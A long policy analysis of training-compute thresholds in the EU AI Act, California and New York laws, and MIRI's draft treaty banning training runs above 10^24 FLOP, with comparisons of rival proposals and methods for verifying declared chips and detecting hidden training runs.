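Casper and colleagues read the Commission's earlier draft as counting a teacher model's training compute toward the total for a model distilled from it, and they supported that. Their example of what a narrower count omits is DeepSeek's V3, whose widely quoted $6 million cost excludes the training of R1, a stronger model from which V3 was partly distilled. The Commission's final guidelines exclude the teacher's compute. In New York, the bill that the legislature passed in 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, but the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible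 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such clause.

### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies take a finished model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its further training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

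Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. But the first company didn't do the extra training, and the second used less than a third of the original amount, so neither would have to notify the Commission. If the second company used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it would become the provider of a model above the threshold and take on the full set of duties.

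Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning once it used 15 percent of the original compute, because experiments showed that fine-tuning with 14.4 percent improved performance by a small but statistically significant amount, about 2 percent. An improvement that small would hardly justify making a company reassess the whole model, so the Commission's higher figure is reasonable for one modification, but it works less well for a series of modifications by different companies.

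California's law has no such fraction. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer "has used, or intends to use", so it probably does not cover a company that makes a modest change to someone else's frontier model. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a model already covered by the bill, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

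### What is known about models near the thresholds

Using a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used to train published models, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Epoch later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

Outsiders can estimate training compute well when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, and anyone can reproduce that figure from the model's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Estimates are less certain when disclosure is partial. OpenAI said that its open model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which comes to 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development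 of superintelligence, puts the model at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. That would require either 67 percent utilisation at 16-bit precision, which is unusually high, or faster low-precision arithmetic.

Developers of many leading models publish neither the chip-hours nor the tokens used in training. Epoch concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published a total for either model, so outsiders are unsure which took more. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but does not require it to publish their compute.

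If Epoch is right, the more capable model needed less compute. Training each model probably took well over 10^25 operations, so the EU threshold would still cover both. But a threshold of 10^26 could have fallen between them, and a law like California's would then have required a public report on only the weaker model.

A bigger problem for the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is that some strong models fall below it. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and describes both it and gpt-oss-120b as near the frontier. Even rough estimates are enough to show that both models are under the threshold.

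### Capability criteria and the right to object

The AI Act lets the Commission reach such models anyway. It can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, tells it what to consider:

- the number of parameters;
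- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy, the tools it can use and the tasks it can do without extra training;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it;
- the number of registered users.

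Annex XIII does not say how to weigh its criteria against each other. A model below 10^25 could qualify on its test results, and a mediocre one might qualify because so many businesses depend on it. Like the clause on missile defences in the 1972 treaty, the annex covers what the parties care about but leaves each case open to dispute. Here, however, the Commission can settle the dispute itself, subject to the courts. A provider can ask it to reconsider a designation after six months.

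A provider whose model is above the threshold can also try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that the model is not among the most advanced, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. Safety measures do not count towards the rebuttal, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the rebuttal succeeds, the provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially.

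The EU AI Act defines the class of models with systemic risk by comparison with "the most advanced models", so the standard rises as models improve. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023 but is well behind it now, and its developer would have a good case that it does not belong in the class. The threshold therefore triggers notification, and the Commission can afterwards correct a model's classification in either direction. Neither California nor New York lets its regulators reclassify individual models.

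### The argument over compute as a trigger

Most of the objections date from 2024, when the EU had just passed its act and California was debating SB 1047. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed number. Many techniques that greatly improved a model added nothing to its training FLOP, and small models regularly outperformed larger, older ones. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter added that a threshold encourages developers to stay under it without making their models any less dangerous. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he too questioned whether cost and compute were the right basis for regulation.

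Heim and Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter to select models for closer examination, with safety measures chosen after later evaluation. Training compute roughly correlates with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. It also correlates with cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Computing providers can help verify it. No other measure had all these advantages. Benchmark scores are closer to what regulators care about, but they are available only after training.

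Heim and Koessler disagreed with Hooker less than the titles of their papers suggest. Heim and Koessler did not claim that compute measures danger, and Hooker's examples are strongest against a law that relies on a compute threshold alone. The EU's system is close to the filter Heim and Koessler describe, since crossing the threshold starts an assessment that can end either way. Hooker's criticism applies more to California's and New York's laws because they do not cover models below 10^26 operations.

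Pistillo and Villalobos later tried to measure how much capability a developer could gain without crossing a threshold. They estimated that reusing an existing model, for example by distillation, can reduce the training compute needed by up to ten times. Expanding a small trained model into a larger one saves 20 to 76 percent compared with training from scratch. Letting a model compute 100 to 1,000 times longer on each answer can typically make up for about 100 times less training. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 if its user paid for the extra inference. This would be very expensive for millions of users, but someone who needed only a few dangerous answers could afford it. They warn that their figures come from experiments designed for other purposes.

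They proposed adjusting the count, so that a developer using one of these techniques would have to treat its model as if it had used more FLOP than it did. That would bring the count closer to capability, but every adjustment factor would be open to dispute. Casper and colleagues preferred a separate threshold for cost. A developer can keep its compute low by paying people to write training data, or keep its costs low by having a model generate the data, but keeping both low would be harder. They also wanted itemised reports that a regulator could audit and that gave reasons for everything left out.

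Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because the compute needed for a given capability falls every year. An early draft of SB 1047 would have accounted for better training methods by covering any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied to them.

The Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. California's process is slower. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the bill's sponsors removed the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a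 model is covered. At present, a developer in California that believes its model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train does not have to tell anyone how it calculated that figure.

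## A proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 operations

The European and American laws let developers train models of any size if they accept the duties that follow, but a draft treaty from MIRI would ban large training runs altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), members of MIRI's technical governance team, proposed it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every kind of thinking, could kill everyone. They want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until developers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join, though Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign.

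### The limits in the draft

The draft relies on four numbers:

| Limit | Applies to | Effect above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | The developer must declare the run and get approval first |
| 10^23 FLOP | Post-training, and any further training of models older than the agreement | Banned |
| 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Banned |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Any cluster of chips | The chips must be at a declared, monitored site |

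Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could enforce that definition by itself, because proof of a breach would come too late. The article therefore adds a presumption that any unauthorised development beyond the numerical limits is aimed at superintelligence. A government caught training a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could not defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose, which is what the Soviet Union did with the Krasnoyarsk radar. It could ask beforehand for an exemption, which the draft allows for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

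Article IV covers training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer submits its training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and gives the treaty's technical body supervised access to the training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an agreed whitelist. The technical body can demand copies of the model during training and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

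A more lenient version, *Article IV*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It lets a developer go ahead if the inspecting agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days, and the agency keeps its findings confidential unless it finds a violation. In the paper's version, the technical body passes all its information to the American and Chinese governments. Each could then judge compliance for itself, as in the American and Soviet treaties, but each would also gain access to the other's training methods.

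Under the draft's counting rules, a developer must count the higher of the operations it performs and their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, so switching to 8-bit numbers does not reduce the total. But the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would together exceed the post-training limit, although each would be too small to declare. The treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions needed a rule on groups of explosions for the same reason. The draft also defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, which seems to exclude generating synthetic training data. The European Commission counts that computation unless the developer publishes the data.

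Scher and colleagues added the separate limit on post-training because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open models that anyone can download, so no treaty could recall them. The draft lets people keep using them but limits how much anyone may improve them. As worded, the limit goes beyond that purpose and also covers post-training of new models. A developer that spent 5 × 10^23 FLOP on pre-training a new model and 2 × 10^23 on post-training would break the rule, even though the total of 7 × 10^23 is below 10^24.

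### Sixteen chips

Article V would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be housed at a site that its government has declared and that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

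This location clause is better designed than the one in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, since it applies to every cluster above a certain size, regardless of purpose. The draft measures a cluster's size by its total speed because there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Two groups of chips in different buildings count as one cluster if a fast connection links them or if they work on the same task.

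Scher and colleagues chose 16 because hardly any private person owns that many H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because a banned run on so few chips would be very slow. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. That figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation, which gives the same speed as 16-bit arithmetic at the H100's full peak. Other assumptions change the result considerably:

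| Arithmetic and utilisation | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40 percent | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 8-bit, 50 percent | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 4-bit, 50 percent | 4 days | 37 days | 1 year |

The last row applies to newer chips that can work with 4-bit numbers. The draft rates a cluster by TPP (speed multiplied by bit length), the measure in the American chip rules, so a cluster at the limit may perform twice as many operations per second each time the bit length halves. Developers may not be able to train a good model entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, but if they could, the two years would shrink to one.

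Post-training is a larger problem, as the middle column shows. The cluster rule makes it slow to train a banned model from scratch, but a small company with 16 unmonitored H100s could exceed the post-training limit in 73 days. It could start from an open model that took hundreds of times as much compute to train. MIRI also admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably detect clusters of this size.

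Confining chips to known sites makes them easier to monitor and disable, but a government could still break out quickly. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours and 10^26 in 12 days, on the draft's assumptions about speed. The Iran deal aimed for a year's warning. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might extend the warning to a decade or more. They decided against it because it would deprive people of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that close monitoring and a credible threat of force would deter a breakout. Article XII permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, but a strike would have to come within days of the expulsion to be useful.

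### Why 10^24?

MIRI would prefer to limit models' capabilities directly, but developers discover those capabilities only after training, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. MIRI therefore proposes limiting training compute instead.

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself, as MIRI admits. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's error in predicting text. Developers can use them to forecast a large model's error from experiments on small ones, but not to predict how low the error must be before a model could design a weapon or run a research project. The forecasts also hold only if training methods and data quality stay the same, and both have improved quickly.

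MIRI therefore describes its threshold as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. Its lower limit is a second gamble, that any illicit research after that date would not make 10^22 FLOP enough. Because a mistake could be irreversible, MIRI thinks the ban should start well below the amount of compute developers already use. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

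The limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train its V3 model and a five-hundredth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A run of that size costs around a million dollars. The limit would stop every leading developer from training its next model. Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 as a precedent, but it hardly affected the American weapons programme. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they also cite, is a closer precedent because the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under it.

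The proposal has more evidence for its lower limit of 10^22 FLOP. Models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident.

Uncertainty about how much compute would make AI dangerous supports a low limit, but it would justify 10^23 or 10^22 operations as well as 10^24. The proposal does not go lower because a lower limit would deprive people of more useful AI and require policing smaller runs, which is difficult. MIRI says it isn't attached to the figure and expects negotiators to revisit it.

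### Rival thresholds

Other proposals contain very different numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several, including plans by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. The highest cap comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025).

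| Proposal | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Strictest limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Above 10^24, only a joint international laboratory may train |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Above 10^24, banned |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Above 10^23, only a joint laboratory; above 2.5 × 10^25, banned |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | No second threshold; developers need a licence |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | No second threshold; tests decide whether a model may go ahead |
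| Aguirre | 10^25 | Above 10^27, banned |

Some of the spread comes from comparing different kinds of rules. PauseAI's 10^25 is the threshold where oversight begins, so it should be compared with the 10^22 threshold in MIRI's draft. But the limits for outright bans also differ widely. Aguirre's is 40 times Bilge's and a thousand times MIRI's.

Aguirre and MIRI disagree mainly about how dangerous present AI is. Aguirre thinks society can probably manage systems about as powerful as today's best, if governments make the effort, and he wants to stop developers from going much further. A cap of 10^27 fits that view, since it is about twice Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. MIRI doesn't think the best current models could cause a catastrophe either, but it suspects they are close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, and it wants a wide margin below those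 abilities. Aguirre also expects a cap to block little of value, because specialised systems need far less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the FLOP used for GPT-4.

A high cap is also easier to enforce. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in about a month, while 10^27 would take 100,000 of them nearly ten months. Intelligence agencies would be very unlikely to miss the second project. MIRI acknowledges this advantage but gives it little weight, because an easily enforced limit is useless if a dangerous model can be trained without exceeding it.

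### How a fixed cap loosens

Even if everyone obeys a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the models it permits can become more capable every year, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. For image recognition, it fell about 2.5-fold a year between 2012 and 2021. MIRI has since written that newer data show a much faster trend, but gave no figure. The table shows how much compute would have been needed when the agreement began to match what a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could later achieve. It includes rates of 6 and 16 to illustrate what "much faster" might mean.

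| Time since the start | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixteenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^27 |

After three years, developers can stay under the cap and train models that once took 27, 216 or about 4,100 times as much compute as it allows, depending on the rate of progress. The lowest of these amounts is slightly more compute than Bilge would allow even a joint laboratory, and the highest is four times Aguirre's cap. The thousandfold gap between Aguirre's and MIRI's caps equals a little over six years of progress at the slowest rate and two and a half at the fastest, so uncertainty about the rate matters as much as the choice of number.

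These calculations have two weaknesses. The estimates mostly describe how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that someone has already reached, and the same savings may not apply to new ones. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design used in almost all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. An inspector relying on the average would have no warning of another such jump.

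The cap would also start to loosen before the agreement took effect. MIRI imagined its draft taking effect one or two years after publication, by which time the cap would be three to nine times as permissive at the threefold annual rate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still judged the proposal technically sufficient "if implemented today" when they published a conference version in July 2026. By then, at the same rate, a cap of 10^24 was about twice as permissive as when the first version appeared eight months earlier.

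### Gains after pre-training

Developers can also get more from a model without a larger pre-training run, as OpenAI appears to have done with GPT-5.

The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training looks strict compared with existing models. It is about 0.02 percent of Epoch's compute estimate for Grok 4 and 2.5 percent of MIRI's for DeepSeek-R1. Even a larger share brought only a small improvement in the fine-tuning experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite.

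R1 suggests that post-training can achieve much more than that. DeepSeek made it by further training the base model behind V3, mainly to reason through problems step by step. Scher and colleagues estimate the training compute at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for R1. These estimates are too rough for the difference to be reliable, but they suggest that the post-training took more than 10^23 FLOP. If so, the draft would have banned it. The estimates don't show how much of the improvement DeepSeek could have achieved within the limit. As methods improve, developers will be able to achieve more within a fixed post-training limit, as they will within the main cap.

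Inference is harder to control because the draft sets no limit on it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a legal model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^26 if it computed for long enough on each answer. Models that predate the agreement would also gain from longer inference, and they start from a higher level of performance.

Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference out of the ban. Inspectors can tell much more easily whether someone is training a new model than whether an old model is doing dangerous research, and supervising inference would require more intrusive monitoring. They also argued that models existing as of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of contributing much towards superintelligence. That argument weakens the longer governments take to agree, because the draft lets people keep using every model that exists when it takes effect.

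Aguirre would also cap inference at 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. That would limit how fast a very large system ran but not how long it worked on a problem. An operator might also divide the work among several systems, so the agreement would need a rule for when to count them as one.

### Lowering the number

The obvious remedy for the loosening is to lower the cap regularly. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review their threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

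In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council consists at first of the United States and China, and either can veto. Scher and colleagues present the veto as protection against pressure to relax the limits. The veto can stop the cap from being raised, but a cap left at 10^24 allows more capable AI over time. A government that wanted more capable AI could therefore block every reduction instead of proposing a higher cap.

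Negotiators could reverse this by scheduling automatic reductions that take effect unless both governments agree to cancel them, much as the Iran deal made the return of UN sanctions the default. But the schedule would have to be based on a guess about the rate of progress. Article XIII of the draft would provide some evidence for correcting that guess, because it lets the technical body test legally trained models to see what a given amount of compute can achieve. Those tests would miss any method a party kept secret.

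A lower cap is also harder to enforce. To offset three years of threefold annual progress, the parties would have to cut the cap to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. With sixfold annual progress, they would have to cut it to 4.6 × 10^21, which 16 H100s can perform in about three and a half days. The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, at the threefold rate from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100 in three years, and inspectors would have to monitor powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

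### Restricting research

The paper concludes that the agreement has to slow technical progress itself. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training across many small sites, improvements in AI chip manufacturing, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted.

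The whitelist in Article IV supports the ban because a developer that used a forbidden method in a declared run would reveal it to the inspectors. Limiting Iran to its oldest type of centrifuge served a similar purpose. A cap on the number of centrifuges restricts less if each centrifuge can enrich more uranium, just as a cap on FLOP restricts less if developers can achieve more with each operation.

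The research ban would help even if it only slowed progress. If it reduced the rate of progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the cap would loosen by a factor of 3.4 in three years instead of 27. But the ban is much harder to verify than the rules on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview many of them, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, though, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

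The boundary of the research ban would also cause disputes. A better method for training a medical model may also improve a general one, and the researcher may not know this in advance. The draft leaves such cases to the technical body, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it only as necessary. Their argument is convincing for holding a compute cap for decades. For a pause of a year or two, a low initial cap might provide enough margin without a research ban, unless progress is near the fastest rate in the table.

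### Capability triggers

The remaining reply is to add a rule about what models can do. PauseAI's proposal covers models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, as well as those above a compute threshold, though the group admits that a capability rule may be hard to enforce. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues uses levels of risk here instead of compute numbers. Only a joint international laboratory could develop a model above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed.

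A joint laboratory is a stricter form of site confinement than Article V, because it confines the dangerous work to one place as well as the chips. But the parties still need a test for which projects belong there. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with no exemption for such a laboratory. Government safety institutes would test models above a compute threshold at intervals during development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause the work.

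Testing during training partly answers the objection that a model's capability is known only after training. A large run lasts for weeks or months, so examiners could test the half-trained model and stop the run. But they would need tests that work, and Scholefield and colleagues describe the present ones as immature. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

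A high score can also be ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer hard biology questions and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs do better with the model's help. Such a trial takes time, and the parties would have to decide whether training could continue in the meantime.

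Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply evidence that a model is safe before going ahead. Nobody would have to prove that a model is dangerous, but the parties must still agree on what evidence of safety is good enough. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would make that decision, and each side might suspect the other of blocking a rival's model for commercial or military reasons. An approval could also become outdated, because someone may later discover a way of prompting the model that makes it far more capable than it was when the examiners tested it.

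## Checking declared chips and finding undeclared ones

To monitor a ban on large training runs, an inspectorate has to establish what the chips at declared sites have been used for and make sure that a government has no large stock of chips anywhere else. In Iran, the IAEA did well at measuring declared uranium and much less well at finding undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that most of the detail in the proposals concerns declared chips, although they expect the search for hidden ones to fail first.

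### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the register. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − verified work − verified idle time

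As with uranium, the same percentage error matters more at a larger site. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform 10^24 operations with 1 percent of its chip-hours for a month. A run of 10^26 operations would take almost all of them. A verifier who can account for 95 percent of the chip-hours could therefore rule out a run of 10^26 but not one of 10^24.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent kinds of check, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. They designed the system to oversee thousands of chips working for several months. A ban at 10^24 operations would require finer checks than the system aims to provide, since 3,000 H100s perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in three months.

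The available methods differ in what they reveal and in how ready they are:

| Method | What it tells or gives the verifier | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether the declared chips are present and have stayed there | Ready, given access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a forbidden run | Ready, but depends on the people |
| Saved model states | Which training run a chip worked on | A design that needs secure chip software |
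| Re-running samples | Whether declared work took place as described | A pilot on one rack |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchanged | Designs, and part of the same pilot |
| Power measurement | Whether a chip's activity fits its declaration | Tests on single chips and simulated sites |
| Bandwidth limits | Assurance that chips cannot easily join a larger run | Probably a small change to existing equipment |
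| On-chip reporting | What software and model a chip ran | Some features on sale, but not secure against a government |

### Inspecting chips at random

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine. While a chip helps to train a model, its memory holds part of the model's weights. In Shavit's scheme, software built into the chip records a hash of those weights at random moments. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them.

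The owner has to keep the weights themselves, along with a transcript of the training (the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model). An inspector later picks a chip at random, looks for signs of tampering, reads the hashes and asks for the transcript behind each one. A false transcript would have to produce the same weights, which Shavit thinks would be very hard to arrange. The inspector then needs only one chip to expose the whole run.

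Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and spends a year on a secret run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations. At the chips' full speed, the run occupies 314 of them, or 0.314 percent. Each chip saves its state once every ten days on average, so a chip in the run has a 95 percent chance of having saved at least one state in the past 30 days. The chance that one random inspection finds evidence is therefore

q = 0.00314 × 0.95 = 0.00298

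and the chance that at least one of n inspections does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With 771 inspections a year, or about 63 a month, the result is 90 percent. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the cheat, because the inspectors return every month. If the chips ran at 40 percent of peak speed, the run would occupy 785 of them, and about 310 inspections would be enough.

If the legal limit is also 9.9 × 10^24, a saved state from before the run crossed the limit does not prove a violation. The 90 percent figure therefore applies only to a run that continues to at least twice the limit. Shavit proposes basing the inspections on half the legal limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

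The number of inspections rises as the limit falls. By the same formula, the owner of 100,000 H100s would face about 75 inspections a year under a limit of 10^26 and about 7,600 under a limit of 10^24. Shavit also estimated the work for a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 anywhere would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000 chips. A limit of 10^24 would require roughly 2,300 inspectors. The IAEA had about 280 active inspectors in 2021.

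These figures assume that every chip runs the logging software and that inspectors know about every chip. Companies have already sold large numbers of chips without the necessary security features. Many AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish such work from training. He would exempt some chips from logging until researchers find one, but a foreign government could then learn nothing about those chips from the inspections.

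### Repeating declared work

The verifier also has to check the transcripts. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier would repeat randomly chosen pieces, each running from one saved version of the model to the next, and compare the results. If 1 percent of the pieces were false, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent were false, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks.

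Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the work, because the verifier might steal the model and the operator might fake the result. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests that detect code and data designed to fool a verifier who repeats only part of the work.

In the summer of 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described two projects on real hardware. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a system to repeat computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. The post is the developers' own account and gives no detection rates, but most of the methods still lack an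 adversarial test of this kind.

Repeating declared work cannot reveal work that the operator left out of the register. Network taps could reveal it by copying the data that chips exchange, so that a verifier can compare the data with the declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking. The paper deliberately does not address undeclared chips.

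### Measuring power

A power meter is attractive because the verifier can own it and the operator's software cannot alter its readings. Researchers have only recently tested how much a verifier can learn from them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, but researchers published several that autumn.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single H200 chip and recorded 17 language models during training and inference, as well as 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training stands out because the current dips regularly, when the chip pauses its main calculations to update the model's weights. Their classifier distinguished between training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for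 models it had not been trained on.

They then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise against a classifier prepared with the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule based on the dip raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, had used readings that the chip reports about itself. Gargiulo and Kulp cite that method's accuracy as 98 percent on average and 43 percent in the hardest case, and point out that an operator could falsify the readings.

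In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that an H200 drew during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so he needed no examples of cheating to build the detector. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

The result depends on the recordings of permitted work. If the inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly while that work runs, so they can at least see that something is wrong. It is worse if the operator trains a model during the recording, because the monitor may then classify training as normal and miss it later, without any increase in false alarms. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to witness the recordings and to test the monitor regularly with training they set up themselves.

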